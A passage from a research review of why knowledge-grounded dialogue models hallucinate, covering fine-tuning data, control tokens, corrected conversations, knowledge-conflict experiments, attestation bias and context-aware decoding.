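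Amplification is therefore a finding about GPT-2 under human labeling, and fine-tuning on these conversations does not always cause it.

### Four untested explanations

Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggested four reasons why models might do worse than their data:

- During training, a model predicts each word from the human's previous words, but in use it continues from its own. One invented detail can therefore lead to more.
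- The standard training objective requires a model to give some probability to every human reply, including the worst ones.
- The researchers sampled words at random from the more probable candidates. A model might give its highest probability to a faithful reply and still produce another.
- The models may reflect "the bias learned from internet text during pre-training".

They left all four to future work and listed as a limitation that they had not investigated the root causes of hallucination in the models. The study is not evidence for pretraining bias because it did not test for it. A test would have required models pretrained on different corpora and fine-tuned on the same conversations. The labels also don't record whether a statement is true, so the results can't show how often the models repeated a common falsehood.

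The audit shows that all three datasets contain a lot of unsupported content, and that models fine-tuned on them produce a lot of it too. This makes it plausible that the models are imitating their training data. But the audit didn't include a model fine-tuned on cleaner conversations, so it doesn't show how much of the models' behavior comes from the data.

### Control tokens

Rashkin and colleagues had already found a way to vary the style of a reply without changing the pretraining or the conversations. Their method, which CTRL follows, labels each training reply with control tokens, special markers $c$ placed at the start of the model's input:

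$$P(u\mid H,K,c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},H,K,c)$$

One token records whether the human reply contains a first-person pronoun such as "I". Another records whether the reply's word overlap with the supplied text is high, medium or low, and a third records whether the classifier judges that the text entails the reply. In training, the tokens describe the human's reply, so the model learns which kind of reply goes with which tokens. In use, the developer always sets the tokens to no first person, high overlap and entailed.

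The tokens raised the share of T5's replies that the classifier judged entailed from 45.1% to 89.0%. This score favors the method because the same classifier assigned one of the tokens, but human raters also found T5 more faithful with the tokens. On a scale from 1 to 5, its faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while its relevance fell only from 4.84 to 4.66. Since T5 can switch styles this easily, it must have learned both styles from the conversations. Much of its unsupported content therefore comes from a learned style that developers can turn off, rather than from an inability to use the text.

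Dziri, Milton and colleagues found a much worse tradeoff when they built their own version on GPT-2. Only 36.0% of its replies contained unsupported content, but another 42.0% were uncooperative, many of them copying long stretches of the text or all of it. Fewer than one in five replies were both supported and cooperative, a smaller share than among the crowdworkers' replies. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the tokens reduced the unsupported share only to 67.0% and 65.2%, about the human level.

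Rashkin and colleagues give examples of failed responses. In one, a person has just said they have no sense of balance, and the reply is a sentence about the use of unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. In another, a person asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill he promotes. The supplied text names Michael Boehm as the grill's creator, but the model with control tokens generates "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Nearly all the content words in this answer come from the text, but the answer contradicts it.

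Rashkin and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 on only the roughly 12,000 replies, out of 73,571, that avoided the first person, had high word overlap with the supplied text and passed the entailment classifier. The classifier classified 91.9% of the resulting model's replies as entailed, twice the rate for a T5 fine-tuned on all the replies. Both models started from the same pretrained T5, so the difference came from the choice of conversations. However, the same classifier both filtered the training data and scored the results, which weakens the test.

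### Correcting the conversations

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which people rewrote the conversations and other people judged the models. Trained crowdworkers checked every reply from the wizard in 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues. The workers had to replace unsupported content with supported content, paraphrase the text without copying segments of it, and have the wizard admit ignorance when the text held no answer. They also added content to empty remarks such as "That's nice" and rewrote uncooperative replies. In all, they edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. Three new workers then checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful.

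In the surfing conversation, the edited wizard says it is a bot that cannot surf, and then paraphrases the definition of a surfer. The other person's next message had asked where the wizard likes to surf, which no longer made sense, so the workers changed it to ask whether there are any "non-ocean waves". The edited wizard answers that lakes and rivers have standing waves, as the supplied sentence states.

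The supplied text can answer the new question. The workers edited 28.1% of the learners' messages. If many of the edits were like this one, it is easier to give faithful answers in the corrected conversations than in real ones.

To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained T5 on either the original or the corrected conversations, and three people rated each of 200 replies per model. Training on the corrected conversations lowered the hallucination rate from 55.8% to 23.2%, although that set was about a third the size of the original. The replies' cooperativeness score also rose from 2.97 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the model, unlike CTRL, became more faithful without ignoring the person.

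The improvement carried over to unedited conversations. On the original Wizard of Wikipedia test set, the hallucination rate was 24.2% for the model fine-tuned on the corrected conversations and 48.0% for the one fine-tuned on the originals. On TopicalChat, the rate was 41.0% for the model fine-tuned on corrected conversations and 71.4% for a T5 fine-tuned on TopicalChat itself. The corresponding rates on CMU-DoG were 48.4% and 68.4%. On the last two datasets, though, the more faithful model was less cooperative.

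A T5 fine-tuned first on the original conversations and then on the corrected ones hallucinated in 20.9% of replies, slightly less often than the model fine-tuned only on the corrected ones. Fine-tuning on the original conversations seems to do little lasting harm if the corrected ones follow.

### Contrastive training

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only replies to imitate. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues added a contrastive objective, which also gives it replies to avoid. For each conversation, the model represents the context (the history and the supplied text) as a vector $\mathbf{c}$ and each candidate reply as a vector $\mathbf{x}$. The dot product $s=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ scores how well the two match. The extra loss is

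$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_k}},\qquad k\le 8$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the faithful reply and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the scores of up to eight unfaithful ones. If there are eight and all nine replies match the context equally well, the fraction is 1/9 and the loss is about 2.2. If $s_0$ is 3 higher than the other scores, the fraction rises to about 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.34.

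Some of the unfaithful replies were original wizard replies that annotators had marked as hallucinated. The researchers generated the others by changing a verb or a name in the supplied text and giving the altered version to a model fine-tuned on the original conversations. The resulting replies are fluent and on topic but don't match the unaltered text.

With the contrastive objective, the hallucination rate was 19.9%, the lowest of any model tested. The paper marks the difference from 23.2% as statistically significant, but it amounts to six or seven replies in 200. Correcting the conversations had a far larger effect than the contrastive term. The contrastive model replied appropriately to 83.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model fine-tuned on the original conversations with a method that drops examples with a high training loss. Most of that gap probably comes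 from the data too, because the corrected conversations include many examples of admitting ignorance.

### The unfaithful replies that remain

Both models started from the same pretrained T5, so the experiment doesn't show how a different pretraining corpus would have changed the results. It therefore doesn't support treating the drop from 55.8% to 23.2% as the share due to fine-tuning and the remaining 23.2% as the share due to pretraining.

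Other factors could explain part of the remaining unfaithfulness. About 5.6% of the corrected replies were still unfaithful, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be unfaithful at about the same rate. That leaves roughly 17 or 18 percentage points. Random sampling of words and mistakes in paraphrasing, such as attaching a property to the wrong thing, may contribute. The higher rates on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat suggest that longer or less familiar texts also cause errors. Memorized knowledge may well contribute too, but nobody sorted the remaining errors by source.

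Even the amount of unfaithfulness left to explain is uncertain. An automatic classifier trained on the original and corrected replies labelled 46.5% and 4.3% of the same two models' replies as unfaithful, but human judges found nearly a quarter of the second model's replies unfaithful.

The drop also reflects changes other than the removal of unsupported statements. In the corrected conversations, the wizard had the persona of a bot, was not allowed to copy and admitted ignorance more often, and some of the learners' questions were changed. A cleaner experiment would alter only one of these at a time. Still, all of the changes were in the fine-tuning data, so the result is good evidence that this data strongly affects how often a model goes beyond the text it is given.

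However, T5's hallucination rate doesn't simply follow the rate in its training data. In the workers' full audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, 71.4% of the original replies were hallucinated, compared with 5.6% of the corrected ones in the later check. That is a drop of about 66 percentage points, while the rate in T5's replies fell by only about 33. T5's replies were more faithful than the original ones and less faithful than the corrected ones, so something other than imitation must also affect the rate.

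### Facts that are new to the model

Crowdworkers who draw on their own knowledge may also write facts that the model never learned in pretraining. A long-standing conjecture is that fine-tuning a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to make up facts in general.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, with closed-book questions. Since there was no supplied text, they counted wrong answers about the world as hallucinations. For each question, they prompted the model many times with different examples, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

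The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate development set was best, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A linear equation fits the results well:

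$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Suppose that half of the dataset is unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and this falls to 36.4% once it has learned the rest. The damage to well-known facts can be much larger. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the questions it had previously got right every time, compared with 98.4% after training only on facts it knew well.

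In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training set first rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall in this way when the training set contained only known facts.

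They also tested why learning new facts makes the model less accurate on facts it already knew. If the model is learning a habit of making things up, any unknown fact should teach it. They invented places and assigned them to real countries, giving some of them names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented facts, the name-like places cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes cut it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, names that the model represented as more similar to those of real cities also caused more forgetting, from 2.1 points for the codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

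Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones. They model the effect of learning one new fact, with subject $x$ and answer $a$, on the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$:

$$\Delta s_y(x_h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_x,\,k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the model's internal representation of a subject, $u$ is the output direction for an answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for "Greece" when the subject is Milan, in proportion to how similar the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are. The representation of a random code has little in common with that of Milan, so learning the code barely changes the scores for Milan.

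This counts against the conjecture about habits but doesn't quite rule it out. A model could learn to guess a country for anything that looks like a place name and treat random codes as a separate case, which would produce much the same pattern.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. If the new facts don't matter, developers can update only the attention layers. This let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. If they do matter, developers can use self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, adding a small number of known facts late in training.

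The effect is smaller with ordinary instructions. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started. Fine-tuning on conversations may also have a small effect. Dziri, Milton and colleagues stopped training GPT-2 when its performance on validation data was best, after 7 or 8 passes through the training data, and the models in the 2024 study showed little harm when their validation performance was best. None of the experiments on factual accuracy gave the model a text to answer from, so they are better evidence about false statements than about unfaithful ones.

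Models fine-tuned on a specialist subject also still draw heavily on knowledge memorized in pretraining. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model added information from pretraining to around 40% of its responses, while it recalled none of the newly introduced entities with uncommon names. The added information can be true, but a reader who expects only the specialist material has no way to identify it.

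### Citation training and newer models

Newer models tested on these conversations have usually had instruction tuning already, so crowdworkers' replies have less influence on their style, but the models still add claims that the supplied text doesn't support. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which Llama2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, confused song titles with album names and listed many songs that could not be verified from the supplied text. It made these errors with each of three standard ways of generating text.

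Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, fine-tuned six models with between 250 million and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of Wizard of Wikipedia, the corrected conversations from FaithDial and a set of customer-service dialogues. Every training reply cited a numbered passage, with an opening such as "According to" and the passage's number. This is meant to teach a model to tie its claims to a source. After training, an automatic check found hallucinations in 0.0% of the English replies from most of the models.

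One of the smallest, LLaMA-3.2-1B, also reached 0.0%, but it wrote no citations in English. Pandya attributes this to the model having learned to avoid specific claims. If so, its perfect score reflects a problem similar to CTRL's, since a model can avoid unsupported statements by telling the person little.

The model's printed replies only partly fit this explanation. One ends in a string of questions about a restaurant booking, but two others make specific claims. The first says a song spent two weeks at number one, where the expected reply mentions only two weeks on the chart. The second confirms a reservation with a reference number that differs from the expected one and looks invented.

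The automatic check may be too lenient. Flan-T5-Base, the smallest model, scored 0.0% for hallucination but only 0.12 out of 1 on a separate measure of consistency with the facts. These scores are hard to reconcile if the check counts every unsupported claim, but they would fit if it flags only outright contradictions. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) also uses looser rules than the 2022 audit. It has a Claude model judge replies to the FaithDial conversations, and the model is told to accept facts from earlier in the conversation and filler with no factual content. Scores from such checks are not comparable with the 55.8% and 23.2% that human raters gave T5.

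A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage. Pandya removed the cited passage from the input and counted how often the citation disappeared, as it should. For Flan-T5-Base, the share rose from 65% to 89% with training. For Mistral-7B it fell from 77% to zero, so the trained model went on citing passages that were no longer there. Pandya suggests that this is a general weakness of models that, like Mistral, process the text and the reply as a single sequence. The evidence for that is thin, because LLaMA-3.2-1B has the same basic design and still scored 63% at the end of training. Gemma-2-2B also scored zero, but it had stopped writing citations on the test examples.

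## When memorized knowledge overrides the supplied text

Pretraining bias leads to unfaithfulness when a model gives its memorized answer even though the supplied text contains a different one. Researchers study this by creating knowledge conflicts, in which the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. They can then usually tell from the answer which source the model used.

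### The capital of Poland

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran the simplest test of this kind in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave a model the statement "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked it for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has followed the text, and one that answers "Warsaw" has relied on memory. They paired each country with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts, which they gave to GPT-2 and to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

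Pythia's pretraining corpus is public, so researchers could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models answered with its real capital instead of the false one in the text. The models were also more likely to repeat the false capital if it was an obscure city, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than if it was a famous one, such as Beijing. Perhaps training on many mentions of Beijing makes a model associate it too strongly with China, but the experiment didn't test this.

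Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. This preference appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and spread to those mentioned less often as the models got bigger.

Frequent mention in the pretraining corpus therefore makes a model more accurate in closed-book tests but less faithful to a supplied text that contradicts what it memorized. The evidence for the second effect is correlational, since Yu and colleagues didn't alter the corpus. Countries that are mentioned often also differ from rarely mentioned ones in other ways, such as how much else the model knows about them.

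### One attention head

Yu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that promote each answer. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to write, and the outputs of all the heads are added together. It is therefore possible to estimate how far a single head $h$ favors "London" over "Warsaw":

$$\Delta_h=(u_{\text{London}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}})\cdot W_h r_h$$

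Here $r_h$ is the head's output, $W_h$ is the matrix that converts it to the model's main representation, and $u$ is the direction in that representation that raises the score of a given word. A negative $\Delta_h$ means the head promotes the memorized answer.

The researchers used 200 sample prompts to pick out one of Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads, in layer 15, that consistently promoted the real capital. When they multiplied its value vectors (the information it copies) by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 26% to 86.2% on the full set of prompts, or 88% according to the paper's abstract. Memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the effect of frequency disappeared.

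This shows that a very small part of a model can determine which source it uses. But a negative multiplier makes the head suppress the real capital instead of just switching the head off, so the result overstates how much the head contributes in normal use. About 31% of the original replies contained neither city, compared with about 10% afterwards, so roughly a third of the increase in answers matching the supplied text came from replies that had not originally given the memorized answer.

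The head seems to handle geography rather than memory in general. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and the same intervention failed on other kinds of fact. With prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google", the intervention reduced both text-based and memorized answers, and the model produced more invalid replies.

Newer work also casts doubt on the idea that memorized knowledge and supplied text simply compete, so that weakening one strengthens the other. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied directions in a model's internal state that have almost no direct effect on its next word. They shuffled the components along these directions among the words of the prompt in four middle layers of Qwen3-8B. On passages with a false fact inserted, this reduced how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the memorized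 one from 88% to 22%. Its answers to simple factual questions without a passage hardly changed. The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%.

This disruption raised the probability of the memorized answer by about as much as that of an arbitrary wrong answer found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. If the text had been suppressing a strong memory, the memorized answer should have gained the most. A model that fails to use its text may therefore give any plausible answer, and an unfaithful answer doesn't have to come from a specific memorized fact.

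It is hard to tell from a reply alone whether a model has used its memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), methods based on the probabilities of individual words scored 0.55 to 0.60 at detecting this, where 0.5 is chance. A method that used the models' internal states scored 0.71 to 0.95.

### A replication on 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They estimated each country's frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia text because most of these models' training data is private.

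They counted a model as showing the frequency effect if its memorized answers correlated with frequency at 0.3 or more and were at least 5 percentage points more common for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen models met both conditions, seven showed a weaker effect, and the remaining seven showed none. The table gives the share of memorized answers for some of the models.

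| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3 14B, base | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger Qwen3 models' results. The first is the amount of training text, reportedly 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. With that much text, even rarely mentioned countries may appear often enough for the model to learn them thoroughly, so frequency stops making a difference. The second is that the general collection may be a poor guide to how often each country appears in Qwen3's corpus.

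Another, simpler explanation for the finished Qwen3-14B is that it almost never gave a memorized answer in this test, so frequency could have little effect. This can't fully explain the result, because the base version gave memorized answers about a quarter of the time for rare and frequent countries alike. The second explanation also looks weak here, because the same frequency estimates predicted the answers of the smaller Qwen3 base models well.

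The wording of the question had a far larger effect than frequency. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorized capital in 0% of prompts that asked the question directly, but in 95% of those that ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete. "Of course" suggests that the answer should come from common knowledge, so the model may have been responding sensibly to a hint. Either way, testing a single wording can't show how strongly a model favors memorized knowledge over the supplied text.

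Larger models gave more memorized answers overall, as in the original study, but the trend varied a lot between model families. On average across six kinds of fact, training after pretraining lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. The researchers prompted the models without the usual chat formatting and limited answers to ten tokens, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. These figures may not apply to the same models in a chat product.

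An answer that matches the text doesn't always mean that the model understood it. When the researchers changed the statement to say that London was not the capital, the smallest Pythia model still preferred "London" to the real capital in 97% of prompts, probably because it was copying the city it had seen. In Pythia-12B, the same change cut the preference for the false capital from 51% to 9%. Low scores for memorized answers can also mean that the model had no memorized answer to give. Several of the smaller models could not name any of the authors in a set of questions about books.

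### Mistaking familiarity for support

Memory can also distort a model's judgment of whether a text supports a claim. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed the second. The models tended to answer yes if the second statement was familiar from training, which the researchers call attestation bias.

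To separate memory from reasoning, they replaced the verb phrase of the first statement with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model, separately, whether the second statement was true, false or unknown. If the model judged it true, they counted it as attested, and then calculated

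$$\frac{P(\text{model answers "entailed"}\mid\text{attested})}{P(\text{model answers "entailed"}\mid\text{not attested})}$$

With random first statements, a perfect judge would almost never answer "entailed", whatever it remembered. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5.

Names seem to trigger the memorized knowledge. When the researchers replaced the people and places with others of the same type, the correct answers stayed the same, but the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized (its recall) fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and to 55.3% with common ones. The more a model's training data contains about a person, the worse the model seems to be at drawing new conclusions about them from a supplied text.

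McKenna and colleagues attribute the bias to pretraining because LLaMA and PaLM showed it without any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning isn't needed. But they inferred what was in the training data from the models' answers, not from the corpus, and a model might also label a statement true because it sounds plausible, even if the statement never appeared in the training text.

A dialogue model with this bias may treat its supplied text as support for a familiar claim that the text doesn't contain. McKenna and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is meant to answer from a company's HR rulebook but might state a rule from its training data instead. Their experiments didn't test such an assistant.

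Later work has mostly studied related biases. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use attestation bias by having the model generate factual variants of a question and taking the answers to them as extra evidence. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) tested the tendency to accept an entailment when the second statement uses a more common verb than the first, another bias that McKenna and colleagues had found. This shortcut often works because general words are more common than specific ones. For instance, "whisper" entails "talk" and is rarer.

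Llama-3-8B scored 74.0 on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and 61.7 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Fine-tuning on entailment examples raised the first score to 85.2 but the second only to 62.5, so most of the apparent improvement came from pairs where the shortcut works. The same problem could affect a fine-tuned model used to check whether a text supports a reply.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the closest recent test of attestation itself, compared syllogisms where the logically correct judgment agrees with intuition to ones where it doesn't. Llama 3.2 3B got 82.0% of the first kind right and 35.2% of the second. The gap was 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Some 2025 models had almost overcome the bias when the task was explicitly about logic. People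 chatting with an assistant rarely set such a task, so the bias might still affect ordinary replies.

### Three situations in which text and memory compete

Studies of knowledge conflict disagree about how often models stick to memory. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites one in which models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time and another in which they followed the text about 96% of the time. He argues that researchers have been comparing different situations, and distinguishes three:

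- The model sees a single text and a question. What matters most is how coherent and assertive the text is.
- The model has already given its own answer when it sees the text. What matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- The instructions specify which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

He tested the idea on five recent models with 450 PopQA questions, measuring popularity by the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Each text was one sentence giving a wrong answer. For the third situation, he used 100 of the questions and told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the text's answer.

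| Model | Text alone, popular subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, popular subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

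When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

The second situation is the most relevant to dialogue. If an assistant answers from memory in one turn and its retriever finds a contradicting page in the next, the earlier answer stays in the conversation. For popular subjects, this made GPT-5.5 and Claude reject the supplied text more than a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected the text only when the answer appeared as its own earlier turn. Telling it in the prompt that it had given the answer before had almost no effect.

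The capitals test belongs to the first situation, since the model sees one statement and a question. According to Jeripity Venkata, a subject's popularity should matter little there. That holds for four of his five models, but the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed the text for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones. It also doesn't hold for Pythia, where frequency had a large effect, so his account may describe recent chat models better than base models. He also didn't vary the quality of the text himself, so his claim about the first situation rests on earlier studies.

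Part of the apparent effect of popularity comes from whether the model already knows the answer. Without any text, the five models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly. In a version of the second situation, Llama followed the text on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. A model is right to keep a correct answer when the supplied sentence is false, and it loses no accuracy by replacing one wrong answer with another.

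### Mismatched texts in dialogue

In real conversations, the supplied text is more often irrelevant or incomplete than contradictory. The 2024 study of Chinese dialogue models by Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the capitals test, illustrates this with three versions of one exchange. The model replies accurately when the text matches the question, but produces false content when the text is about something else or contains extra details. The researchers attribute the false content to memorized knowledge, but they didn't measure the effects of irrelevant text and extra details separately, and the model could also have misused the extra details.

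Padding has unpredictable effects in the capitals test as well. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers taken from the text from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the share in all 31 models. When the padding was a list of true statements about other countries' capitals, nearly all the Pythia models followed the false statement less often. Retrieval systems commonly have a similar problem when they return passages that are on the right subject but not about the specific thing asked.

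### Wrong names in systems built on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl). Giving a dialogue model triples instead of prose makes it easier to check whether the supplied facts support each name in its reply.

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a set of human conversations based on such triples. In one exchange, the model was given the fact that Roald Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. It replied that he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. Both men are famous British authors with many well-known titles, so it is plausible that the model confused associations from pretraining.

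Human judges found hallucinations in 21% to 40% of the model's replies, depending on how it selected its words. The rate was lowest when it always chose the most probable word and highest when it sampled from the 20 most probable. In 70% to 83% of the hallucinated replies, the model's only fault was adding something the graph didn't support. The rest misused a relation in the graph, and some of those also added unsupported information.

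*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) divides these errors into eight types. The most common was an unsupported name similar to the expected one, which occurred in 9% to 16% of all replies. Unsupported names unlike the expected one occurred in 3% to 10%. We would expect similar names if the model were drawing on associations from pretraining, but they would also result if it stored the right name imprecisely.

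Fine-tuning is a rival explanation. In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the human replies mention names that neither the conversation nor the nearby part of the graph supports, so a model trained on them learns to often add an extra title or actor. The model could be adding names because it imitates these replies, while pretraining determines which names it picks. Neither study tested this. It would explain why the additions are so often wrong, since the crowdworkers could look up or remember a real title, whereas GPT-2 had only associations from pretraining.

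### What the swap tests miss

In the capitals test, the text always contains an answer to the question, and the test records whether the model uses that answer. Such a test would miss most errors in graph-based dialogue. For example, the triple about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* doesn't contradict the claim that Dahl wrote *The Time Machine*, because authors can write many books. A reply could repeat everything in the supplied text correctly and still be unfaithful because it adds that claim.

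The same is true of the crowdworker who added "Pacific" to a sentence about ocean waves. A model can pass every swap test and still add such details, because nothing in the text contradicts them. Instructing it to prefer the text over its memory might not help either, because the two don't conflict. It would need to detect that the text doesn't include the detail and then leave it out.

Real retrieved text also seldom contradicts a model's knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DRUID, a collection of claims paired with web documents, in which such conflicts are rare. Models reject these documents less often than artificial ones. Knowledge-conflict experiments show that memory can override a text, but their percentages are therefore not estimates of how often it does so in practice.

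### Retrieval as a remedy

If a model uses its memory to fill gaps, supplying the missing facts should reduce its errors. In "Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation" (2021), Shuster and colleagues compared chatbots that had a retriever with versions that answered from memory, and found that retrieval reduced hallucination. The memory-only versions had no text to be unfaithful to, so the comparison mainly concerns false statements.

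Results from Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They labeled true replies by whether the supplied text supported them. Supported replies were more common than unsupported ones in every model they tested, so most of the models' true replies depended on having a good text.

The scientists' profiles that nearly eliminated errors on TrapQA were accurate and relevant, but retrieved documents tend to be less so. According to more recent work by Augenstein, models make more use of documents that are similar to the question and written assertively, such as fact-checking articles, and are less faithful to long ones.

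Augenstein's group built DynamicQA, a set of questions about permanent, changing and disputed facts, and measured how far a contradicting text shifted a model's answers. The text shifted answers more for permanent facts than for changing ones. This is worrying because retrieval is supposed to help most when memorized knowledge is out of date. One possible reason is that the pretraining corpus already contains many different answers from different years, and the new text is only one more. Jeripity Venkata found no such pattern on PopQA, but most PopQA questions are about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film or wrote a book.

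### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how a model picks its words. At every step, the program runs the model twice, once with the supplied text $K$ and once without it. It then favors the words that the text made more probable. Leaving out the earlier words of the reply to keep the notation short, the new probability of a word $w$ is

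$$P_{\mathrm{CAD}}(w)\propto P(w\mid H,K)\left(\frac{P(w\mid H,K)}{P(w\mid H)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $H$ is the conversation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=0$, the model works as usual.

Suppose the supplied text gives London as the capital of Poland, and the model can answer with one of only three words. The first two columns of numbers are invented, and the third is calculated from the formula with $\alpha=1$.

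| Next word | With the text | Without the text | Context-aware decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.976 |
| Warsaw | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| Kraków | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

Before rescaling, the score for "London" is $0.40\times 0.40/0.01=16$, and the score for "Warsaw" is $0.50\times 0.50/0.90\approx 0.28$. The ordinary model would most likely answer "Warsaw", but the corrected one almost always answers "London".

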